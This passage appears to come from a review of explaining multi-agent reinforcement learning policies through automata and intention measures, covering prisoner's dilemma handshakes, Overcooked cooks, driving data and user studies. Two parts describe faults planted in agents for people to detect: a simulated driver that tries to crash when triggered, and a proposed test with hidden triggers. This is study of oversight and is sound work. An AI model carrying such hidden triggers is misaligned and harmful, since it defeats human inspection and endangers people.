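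The term "self-recognition" overstates what the machines do, because they check only a few moves and any player who makes those moves passes. The machine that plays C, D, D also cooperates with Fortress3 and Fortress4, which use a similar opening. A real copy could fail if an error changed one of its opening moves, and Knight and colleagues expect that noise might make handshakes brittle.

The best evidence about the handshake's purpose comes from comparing machines trained for different objectives. In the preprint, Knight and colleagues tested how often 13 copies of a strategy would eliminate a single newcomer. The machine that opens with C, C, D did so in 99.7 per cent of cases on average, and the eight-state machine, which has no handshake, in 95.9 per cent. A strategy with no advantage would do so in 92.9 per cent. As a lone newcomer, however, the handshaking machine ranked 46th of 164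 strategies at taking over. The best newcomer was a 16-state machine trained for high tournament scores. The machines trained for high scores do not appear to have handshakes, and Knight and colleagues conclude that handshakes emerged because of the training objective.

Nobody trained the C, C, D machine to win matches, but an observer without this comparison could easily infer that its goal was to beat each opponent. In the tournament described in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, it outscored about 136 of its 175 opponents head to head but was not among the 15 highest scorers overall.

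The machine also does not represent the goal that training selected for. Its only input is the opponent's last move, so its state can hold only information about what the opponent has done in this match. None of its states represents a population, even though its behaviour protects a population of copies.

### A number for intention

Nobody can trace every path by hand through thousands of situations, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate a number from the policy graph, a model built from records that gives the observed probability of each action and next situation. They start with the observer's guess about what the agent wants, which they call a desire. A desire $d$ consists of a set of situations $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that fulfils the desire in those situations. For "serve soup", the situations are those in which the agent holds a soup and faces the serving area, and the action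 is to interact.

The attributed intention $I_d(s)$ is the probability that an agent in situation $s$ will go on to fulfil $d$. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead there:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,d)} P(p)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last}(p)).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,d)$ contains every path that leads from $s$ to a situation in $S_d$ without fulfilling the desire on the way. $P(p)$ is the product of the transition probabilities along $p$, and $\text{last}(p)$ is the situation where $p$ ends.

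Take a graph with three situations. From A, the agent goes to B with probability 0.8 and to E with probability 0.2. From E, it returns to A with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. At B, it fulfils the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. The value at B is therefore 0.9. From A, the direct path contributes $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A path with one detour through E contributes a tenth as much, because $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and each further detour divides the contribution by ten again. The total is

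$$I(A) = 0.72 + 0.072 + 0.0072 + \dots = 0.8.$$

At E, the agent has an even chance of getting back to A, so the value is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' program works backwards from the goal and stops following a path when its contribution falls below a small limit, usually 0.0001. The observer then chooses a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which they will say the agent has the intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent has the intention at A and B but not at E.

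The threshold involves a trade-off, which the researchers measure with two numbers. Interpretability is the share of time that the agent spends in situations with an attributed intention. Reliability is the average probability of fulfilment in those situations. If every episode of the example starts at A, the agent spends 50 per cent of its time at A, 40 per cent at B and 10 per cent at E:

| Threshold | Situations with the intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
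|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | A, B, E | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | A, B | 90% | 84% |
| 0.85 | B | 40% | 90% |

A program can also use the values to answer questions about the agent. It lists every desire above the threshold to show what the agent intends, and follows the graph towards the highest values to show how the agent will fulfil a desire. To explain why the agent took an action, it calculates how much that action would raise the value on average.

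The answer to the "why" question can be awkward because the expected rise is exactly zero when the agent always takes the same action in a situation outside $S_d$. The situation's value is already an average over what the agent does there. In the example, an agent with only one action at A has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 0.4, which cancel out. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues allow for this by treating the action as a gamble and reporting the chance of a gain separately. For one cook holding a dish in front of a finished soup, the explanation was that interacting had a 99 per cent chance of raising the probability of serving by 0.01.

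### Cooks and cars

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on the Overcooked agents, using three desires: putting the first onion in a pot, adding another onion and serving soup. In the divided kitchen, at a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to the trained agent on the side with the pots and serving area 77 per cent of the time, with a 91 per cent probability that the agent would fulfil it. In the kitchen where both cooks can reach everything, one cook in each pair mostly delivered and the other mostly cooked. The method attributed an intention to the delivery cooks only about 15 per cent of the time. They appeared idle for most of the remaining time, and none of the three desires covers waiting for soup.

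Periods with no attributed intention can be as informative as the numbers. In one run in the divided kitchen, the human-collaborating agent had no attributed intention between about steps 200 and 280. The recording showed that both pots held soup, so the only useful thing left to do was deliver it. That required a plate, but the partner across the counter kept passing onions, so the gap in the graph pointed to a problem with the partner.

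In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to 830 recorded driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. They defined safe desires, such as keeping to a lane or braking for pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as driving past a stop sign. At a threshold of 0.5, the vehicle had a safe intention 75.4 per cent of the time, with a 91.6 per cent probability of fulfilment. It had an unsafe intention 6.2 per cent of the time, with an 85.9 per cent probability of fulfilment. Lane keeping accounted for most of the total. The vehicle had an attributed intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk only 1 per cent of the time.

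In one scene, the measure registered a lane change after the vehicle had begun it, a delay that Montese and colleagues traced to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map. In the same scene, another car cut in without signalling and the vehicle braked. The best reason for braking that could be found in the graph was a 20 per cent chance of raising the probability of a left lane change by 0.008. Avoiding a collision is a far more plausible reason, but it was not on the list of desires.

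The definitions can also make ordinary driving look suspicious. "Approach stop sign" and "ignore stop sign" apply to the same situations and differ only in whether the vehicle brakes or stops. The data contain two frames per second, so a driver who coasts towards a sign for half a second and then brakes normally will fulfil the desire to ignore it and then the desire to obey it. Some of the 3.2 per cent of the time when the vehicle supposedly intended to ignore a stop sign may therefore be harmless.

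### What the number leaves out

The observer supplies the goals, so the method can only confirm or reject the observer's guesses. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer it to searching for goals automatically. A statistical search may pick up spurious patterns, and it would leave readers to work out why an agent should want what the search found. A wrong guess also tends to show up as a low score. For instance, none of the three desires could explain the cooks in the divided kitchen who had no access to a pot or the serving area. The researchers suggest adding desires for these cooks, such as putting an onion on the counter. However, an observer who keeps adding desires will eventually find one that fits almost anything the agent does.

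Agents without any strategy can score well on reliability. An agent that chose its actions at random appeared highly reliable at a threshold of 0.5, because in a few situations random moves nearly always eventually fulfil a desire. The agent spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in those situations, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues read reliability together with interpretability. They plot one against the other for every threshold, and the random agent does badly on the whole curve. This works for a random agent, but a competent agent may also pass through situations where almost any behaviour would reach the goal. A high value there is poor evidence of intention unless other policies would have done worse.

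Reliability is calculated from the graph, although its name suggests a success rate observed in play. It averages only values above the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.5 it cannot fall below 50 per cent. A missing predicate can also distort it. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel only if it entered a corridor from the north, but the corridor's node does not record the direction. The graph then underestimates the chance of delivery at the north entrance and overestimates it at the south entrance. Researchers could detect this by holding back some episodes and counting how often the agent fulfilled the intention from each situation.

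The number depends on the partner's choices as well as the agent's. Suppose E in the worked example is a doorway blocked by another robot, which clears it half the time. If that robot cleared it 90 per cent of the time instead, the value at E would rise from 0.4 to 0.79, and the first robot would then have an attributed intention at E without any change in its own policy. Similarly, in the episode with the missing plate, a cook that has to wait for a plate is less likely to serve soup soon, so its attributed intention can fall even though it still wants to serve soup.

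A plan that the agent seldom carries out may be missing from the recorded episodes, and even a recorded plan can stay below the probability threshold for attributing an intention. If the plan's trigger occurs in 1 per cent of episodes and the agent then always acts on it, the probability at the start of an episode that the agent will carry out the plan is only 0.01. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend inspecting stretches of play without an attributed intention, but this cannot reveal a plan that never runs in the recorded episodes.

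An advantage of a policy automaton is that it shows how an agent would respond even to actions its partner never takes. Against a partner who always cooperates, the intention to retaliate attributed to tit for tat is zero. This is correct as a forecast, but the automaton's transitions still show that tit for tat would defect if its partner did.

### What the agent itself represents

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a desire as a hypothesis that comes from the human habit of attributing purposes to things, and do not claim to have found a mental state. They aim to test such hypotheses over many episodes so that observers do not rely on a few striking ones. They admit that attributing intentions to an opaque agent may not be formally correct, but argue that it is useful because people constantly explain behaviour this way. They cite the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that about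 three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give the person's reasons.

The definition of intention comes from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who in 1990 described it as choice with commitment. The probability of success is a poor measure of commitment. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win but has only a tiny chance, while a robot that wears down the floor on every delivery is certain to do so without necessarily aiming to. A better test would be to block the agent's way and see whether it finds another route to the same goal. If it gives up on one route but never looks for another, it may just be following a fixed sequence.

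*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) takes a similar approach to intention but uses the more cautious phrase "evidence of intentional behaviour". It models the agent as a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and defines intentions in terms of reaching a goal at any point in the future. Because the policy has no memory, the state has to include all the information the agent uses to decide. For tit for tat, that would include the machine's internal state. The product construction that Brice and colleagues use similarly builds one player's memory into the game itself.

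None of these definitions separates what an agent wants from what it believes. A car that drives past a stop sign may have detected the sign and carried on, or may never have detected it. Montese and colleagues' "ignore stop sign" covers both cases. At night, they never attributed to the vehicle an intention to obey or ignore stop signs. They suggest that the vehicle's vision might be limited, the labels might be inaccurate, or the night scenes might come from areas without stop signs.

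*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that combine learning with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, describes one way to take beliefs into account. It is Julian Jara-Ettinger's proposal to infer intentions by running a simulated reinforcement learner in reverse. An observer guesses what the agent believes and wants, simulates how a learner with those beliefs and desires would act, and keeps the guesses that match the agent's behaviour. The observer would keep both the guess that a car wants to obey the law but has not detected the sign and the guess that it has detected the sign but does not care. Comparing recordings with the sign hidden and in plain view could show which guess is right, because the car would change its behaviour only if it wanted to obey.

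Even the best match would only describe the behaviour, and the network might work quite differently. It might compare possible futures with a stored goal, or it might have learned a separate response for each situation without storing a goal. If the two kinds of network choose the same actions after every history, they have the same smallest automaton, as Crayton's rearranged networks did. To find out which kind they have, researchers would need to change the network's internal activity. They could look for a part of the memory that seems to represent the goal, alter it, and see whether the agent heads for a different goal from many starting points. An automaton can help with that search, because each of its states marks a set of histories that the network must be able to distinguish from the others.

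## Studies with people: do readers understand the models?

All of these uses depend on someone reading the automaton correctly. A reader could overlook, for example, a threat stored in a state that ordinary play never visits. Researchers have tested how well people understand agents, but mostly with decision trees, logical rules, video clips and summaries of play rather than automata.

### What counts as understanding

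The most direct test is to ask people what the agent will do next. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a summary of a policy and then predicted its actions in states that were not in the summary. The states had to be new because participants could otherwise repeat the actions they had just seen.

A study's result can depend on which question participants are asked. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten recordings of an agent in a grid world, then had to pick out how it would behave from a different starting room. People who had watched randomly chosen recordings were right 4 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those whose recordings came from the paper's method, though each group had only ten people. On the easier question of whether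 the agent would succeed, the two groups were right 63 and 69 per cent of the time, respectively.

Researchers can also ask readers general questions about behaviour, such as whether one robot always waits for another, or plant a fault and see who finds it. Answers to all these tests can be marked right or wrong.

Many studies instead ask people to rate how well they understood, but someone who misreads a diagram may still rate it as clear. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers in the field often consult no users, and tend to rely on such ratings when they do. Ratings are not always misleading, but checking them requires measuring accuracy too. In a small test in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people guessed which way a robot would steer,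 and greater satisfaction with the explanations went along with better guesses.

### Who does what in a team of robots

The most informative tests on teams trained by MARL are two small studies in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng. The paper summarises each episode as a Hasse diagram, a graph in which each node is a completed task, labelled with the robots that did it, and arrows show which tasks came before others. Participants saw this information in the form of a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules, for the three plans that occurred most often in 100 episodes.

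The comparison condition looked more like a set of automata. It showed a separate policy graph for each robot, side by side, with that robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. Each of the 20 participants answered six questions with each format, such as which robots were most likely to do a task or whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the tables and 3.1 with the graphs, and took about the same time with both.

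Boggess and colleagues point out that separate graphs can mislead even someone who reads each of them correctly. Suppose two robots divide their work like this:

| Share of episodes | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | fights the fire | clears the obstacle |
| 30% | fights the fire | checks the stairs |
| 40% | clears the obstacle | fights the fire |

Fighting the fire is the most likely task for each robot, so the highlighted paths would show both robots at the fire, which never happens. With separate policy automata, the reader would also have to work out the joint behaviour.

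Participants already knew how many questions they had answered correctly when they rated both formats on seven qualities, including understanding and trust. Only the ratings for completeness differed significantly, so ratings alone would not have shown most of the difference between the formats.

The tables may work less well for larger teams. With nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 episodes of a search-and-rescue problem produced different diagrams, so the three most frequent plans would cover 3 per cent of the episodes. A Hasse diagram is also less like an automaton than a policy graph is, because it has no loops and records only what the robots completed. A reader therefore can't use it to look up how a robot would respond to something unexpected.

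In the other study, 21 people read short written answers to questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" The new explanations distinguished tasks that must come first from tasks that might have to. The comparison explanations merged the conditions from each robot's own graph and left out the uncertain ones. Participants answered more questions correctly with the new explanations. The average gain was 2.2, 3.0 and 2.7 times the standard deviation of individual gains for the three types of question. All seven ratings were also higher.

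Those effects are very large, but the questions favoured the new explanations. One question offered "maybe" as an answer, and another asked for every task that could come next, while the comparison text listed only what was certain. The study is good evidence that readers need to know what is uncertain, but it can't show which format works better when both contain the same information.

### Timetables for StarCraft

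*Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses a timetable to explain how four trained tanks fight in the video game StarCraft. The timetable reduces a winning episode of 254 steps to 26 entries, such as "east" for steps 9 to 16 and "attack enemy 2" for steps 61 to 68. An action appears if at least two tanks took it, but the timetable doesn't identify which tanks.

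Participants watched five games in each of two scenarios, with and without explanations, and rated six statements from 1 to 5. The researchers report overall agreement of 86.67 per cent in the simpler scenario and 83.33 per cent in the harder one. They do not give the number of participants.

The successor study, *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026), had 31 participants and a similar design. Median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were all between 3.8 and 4.0. Participants did not have to answer any questions about the tanks' behaviour, and they had no other explanation to compare. One of the statements they rated was that the explanation "contains accurate information", which they could check against the video but not against the policy.

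One could write such a timetable as a very limited automaton. Its states are periods of time, and it moves from one to the next whatever the enemy does, much like the Bowling machines that Koul and colleagues extracted. In the simpler *MEASE* scenario, tanks that followed the timetable won 93.2 per cent of their battles, while the trained policy won 93.7 per cent. The listed actions are therefore enough to win most battles there, but a reader can't learn from them how the trained tanks would respond to an enemy that behaved differently.

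*MEASE* also reports results that could be used for a better test. Early in the battle, the timetable has tanks moving north and south to spread out. When the researchers changed "south" to "west", the win rate fell only to 88.1 per cent, but when they removed the spreading moves it fell to 19.8 per cent. They could have shown people both altered timetables and asked which would lose more often. This could help distinguish people who understood the strategy from those who only found the timetable easy to follow.

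### Working alongside a readable agent

A study using Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, gives better evidence that a readable policy helps people predict an agent. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), 48 people watched a human player and a robot teammate build a house. The robot used small decision trees, each with four leaves. Everyone watched three episodes: one with no explanation, one with a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, and one with the trees on screen and the active branch highlighted.

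Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the recording and asked participants multiple-choice questions. Both kinds of explanation improved answers about how the robot was making its decisions. Only the trees gave a significant improvement over no explanation on questions about what the robot would do next, or what it would do if its inputs changed. This is encouraging for automata, which support the same kind of reasoning, but the researchers designed these trees by hand, and a trained policy might be much less tidy.

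Being able to predict the robot did not necessarily make people better teammates. When 30 people built the house with the robot, the 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the trees. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations, and longer still when the display showed more of the policy. Paleja and colleagues suspect that reading the display took these players more time than it saved. They divided people into fast and slow players only after looking at their building times, so the difference between the groups needs to be tested again.

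Participants nevertheless rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees. The researchers had told them they would play with three different robots, but all three had the same policy.

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to comparing readable and neural policies. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played Overcooked with a trained teammate. One group had a neural teammate and no explanation. The other four groups started with a teammate that used a tree policy. One of these groups could not see the tree, one could see it between rounds, one could see and edit it, and one could see it as it continued to train.

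Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the team's score. In the more complex of the two kitchens, people who could edit the tree did better than people who could only look at it. The neural teammate scored higher than the fixed trees in both kitchens, whether or not players could see the tree.

There are several possible reasons for the null result:

- With ten people per group, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.
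- After pruning, the trees had just two and three leaves, so players may have worked out the policy by watching it.
- The researchers measured scores and ratings, not predictions. People may have understood the teammate better without being able to do anything useful with the knowledge.

The neural policy also outscored the tree with simulated partners, averaging 403 points to 315 in one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other. Its advantage with people is therefore weak evidence about readability. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also pairs readable policies with human partners in Overcooked, but it measures reward rather than what the partners understood.

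In two studies, readers with relevant technical experience benefited more from decision trees. In the 2024 Overcooked study, people familiar with decision trees improved more over repeated rounds in the more complex kitchen. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that computer science experience raised the number of correct answers more for people given a tree than for people given a written explanation. A test on engineers may therefore overestimate how much an automaton would help a warehouse worker.

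### Missing the fault

An automaton's main advantage over a recording is that it shows what the agent would do in situations that have never come up. To benefit from this, people have to check the whole model for problems, and they may be bad at it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "always avoid this area" or "reach the flag within ten steps". Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

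Participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, because half of the rule sets were valid. Participants tended to approve the rules and did worst on rule sets that allowed some losing plans. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants found one winning plan and stopped looking.

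Each rule set appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants preferred the English. They were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were highly confident in both cases, although people more familiar with formal methods did score somewhat better.

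These rules limited what a team could do. A policy automaton instead gives the action at each step, so following one path through it should be easier, but checking every path is a similar task. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable or made similar claims, and none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, planted a fault in a simulated driver. The driver behaved normally until it was in a particular lane and position relative to another car, then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used a search tool that let them request clips by describing how a clip should start, end and develop, and the other five received a fixed selection. The researchers report better results with the search tool, but the groups are too small to show how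 much better. The tool converts each request into an automaton and uses it to search the recordings, but users never see the automaton.

In a separate test, 40 people without special training matched requests to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing the cars' positions or from ignoring conditions on what happened between the start and end of a clip. Readers of an automaton also have to keep track of what happens along the way.

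### Counting states instead of asking people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use the size of a model as a substitute. But models of the same size can differ in how easy they are to understand. The 401-state counter described earlier can be summed up in a sentence, while nobody could do that for a 401-state machine with random transitions. The number of states also doesn't reflect whether the inputs have meaningful names or whether the reader must combine several machines.

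Kohler and colleagues tried to improve on counting parts by using the two measures introduced earlier, running time and length in bytes. They applied these to about 40,000 policies, which were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. The results broadly matched earlier user studies, in which people found ordinary trees easier than models built on equations. No type of policy offered the best balance of readability and reward on every task.

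This agreement supports using the measures to compare broad types of model. The collection contained no automata, though, and the agreement doesn't show that the measures can predict which of two automata a person will understand. Written out in full, the counter and the random machine would have similar lengths and running times. In the capture-the-flag study, the length and nesting of the rules did not significantly predict accuracy, but the rules were all fairly short and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the complex ones.

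In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) argue for measures that don't depend on a particular audience. They extract logical rules from trained agents and calculate how well the rules match the agents' behaviour, how much each feature matters, and how far apart two sets of rules are. These measures can show that two teammates are learning similar policies, but not whether readers will understand the rules.

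In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people tried to work out what a decision tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network would each do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them higher. The paper reports the times and ratings but leaves out the most useful number, which is how many answers were correct.

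### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to compare how well people understand a policy automaton and a neural policy with explanations in a multi-agent task. Such a comparison is difficult partly because separately trained policies behave differently, as they did in Overcooked. If people predicted one policy better, its behaviour might simply have been easier to guess.

Researchers could compare automata and networks that behave the same way by training a network to imitate each automaton. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player can face only 1,023 different sequences of earlier opponent moves, so researchers could check that the network and the automaton agree on all of them. Every question would then have the same right answer for both. One group of participants would receive the automata, and another would receive the best available explanations of the networks,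 such as selected clips and written answers to "when" and "why not" questions. A third group would see only ordinary recordings, to show how much people learn just by watching.

All three groups would answer the same questions, including some about situations that normal play never reaches. For example, one question would ask what each player does in round 7 if tit for tat plays grim trigger and grim trigger defects by mistake in round 5. (Tit for tat cooperates and grim trigger defects.) Other questions would ask people to find a planted trigger. Half of those machines should have no planted trigger, so that someone who approves or rejects every machine gets only half marks.

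The study should use machines of several sizes, perhaps 2, 8 and 32 states, with a regular and an irregular machine at each of the larger sizes to separate the effect of size from that of complexity. Testing teams of two and three agents would show how quickly readers lose track as the number of joint states grows. Researchers should record accuracy and time for every question, and collect ratings before telling people their scores. They should also measure each person's experience beforehand, because it seems to matter a lot.

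The study would have to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups, it would need about 64 people in each group, or 192 across all three.

Networks trained to copy small automata may be unusually simple, so a follow-up should use agents that learned together from reward. Researchers would extract an automaton from each network and grade every reader's answers against the network's behavior, so any mismatch between the automaton and the network would lower readers' scores.
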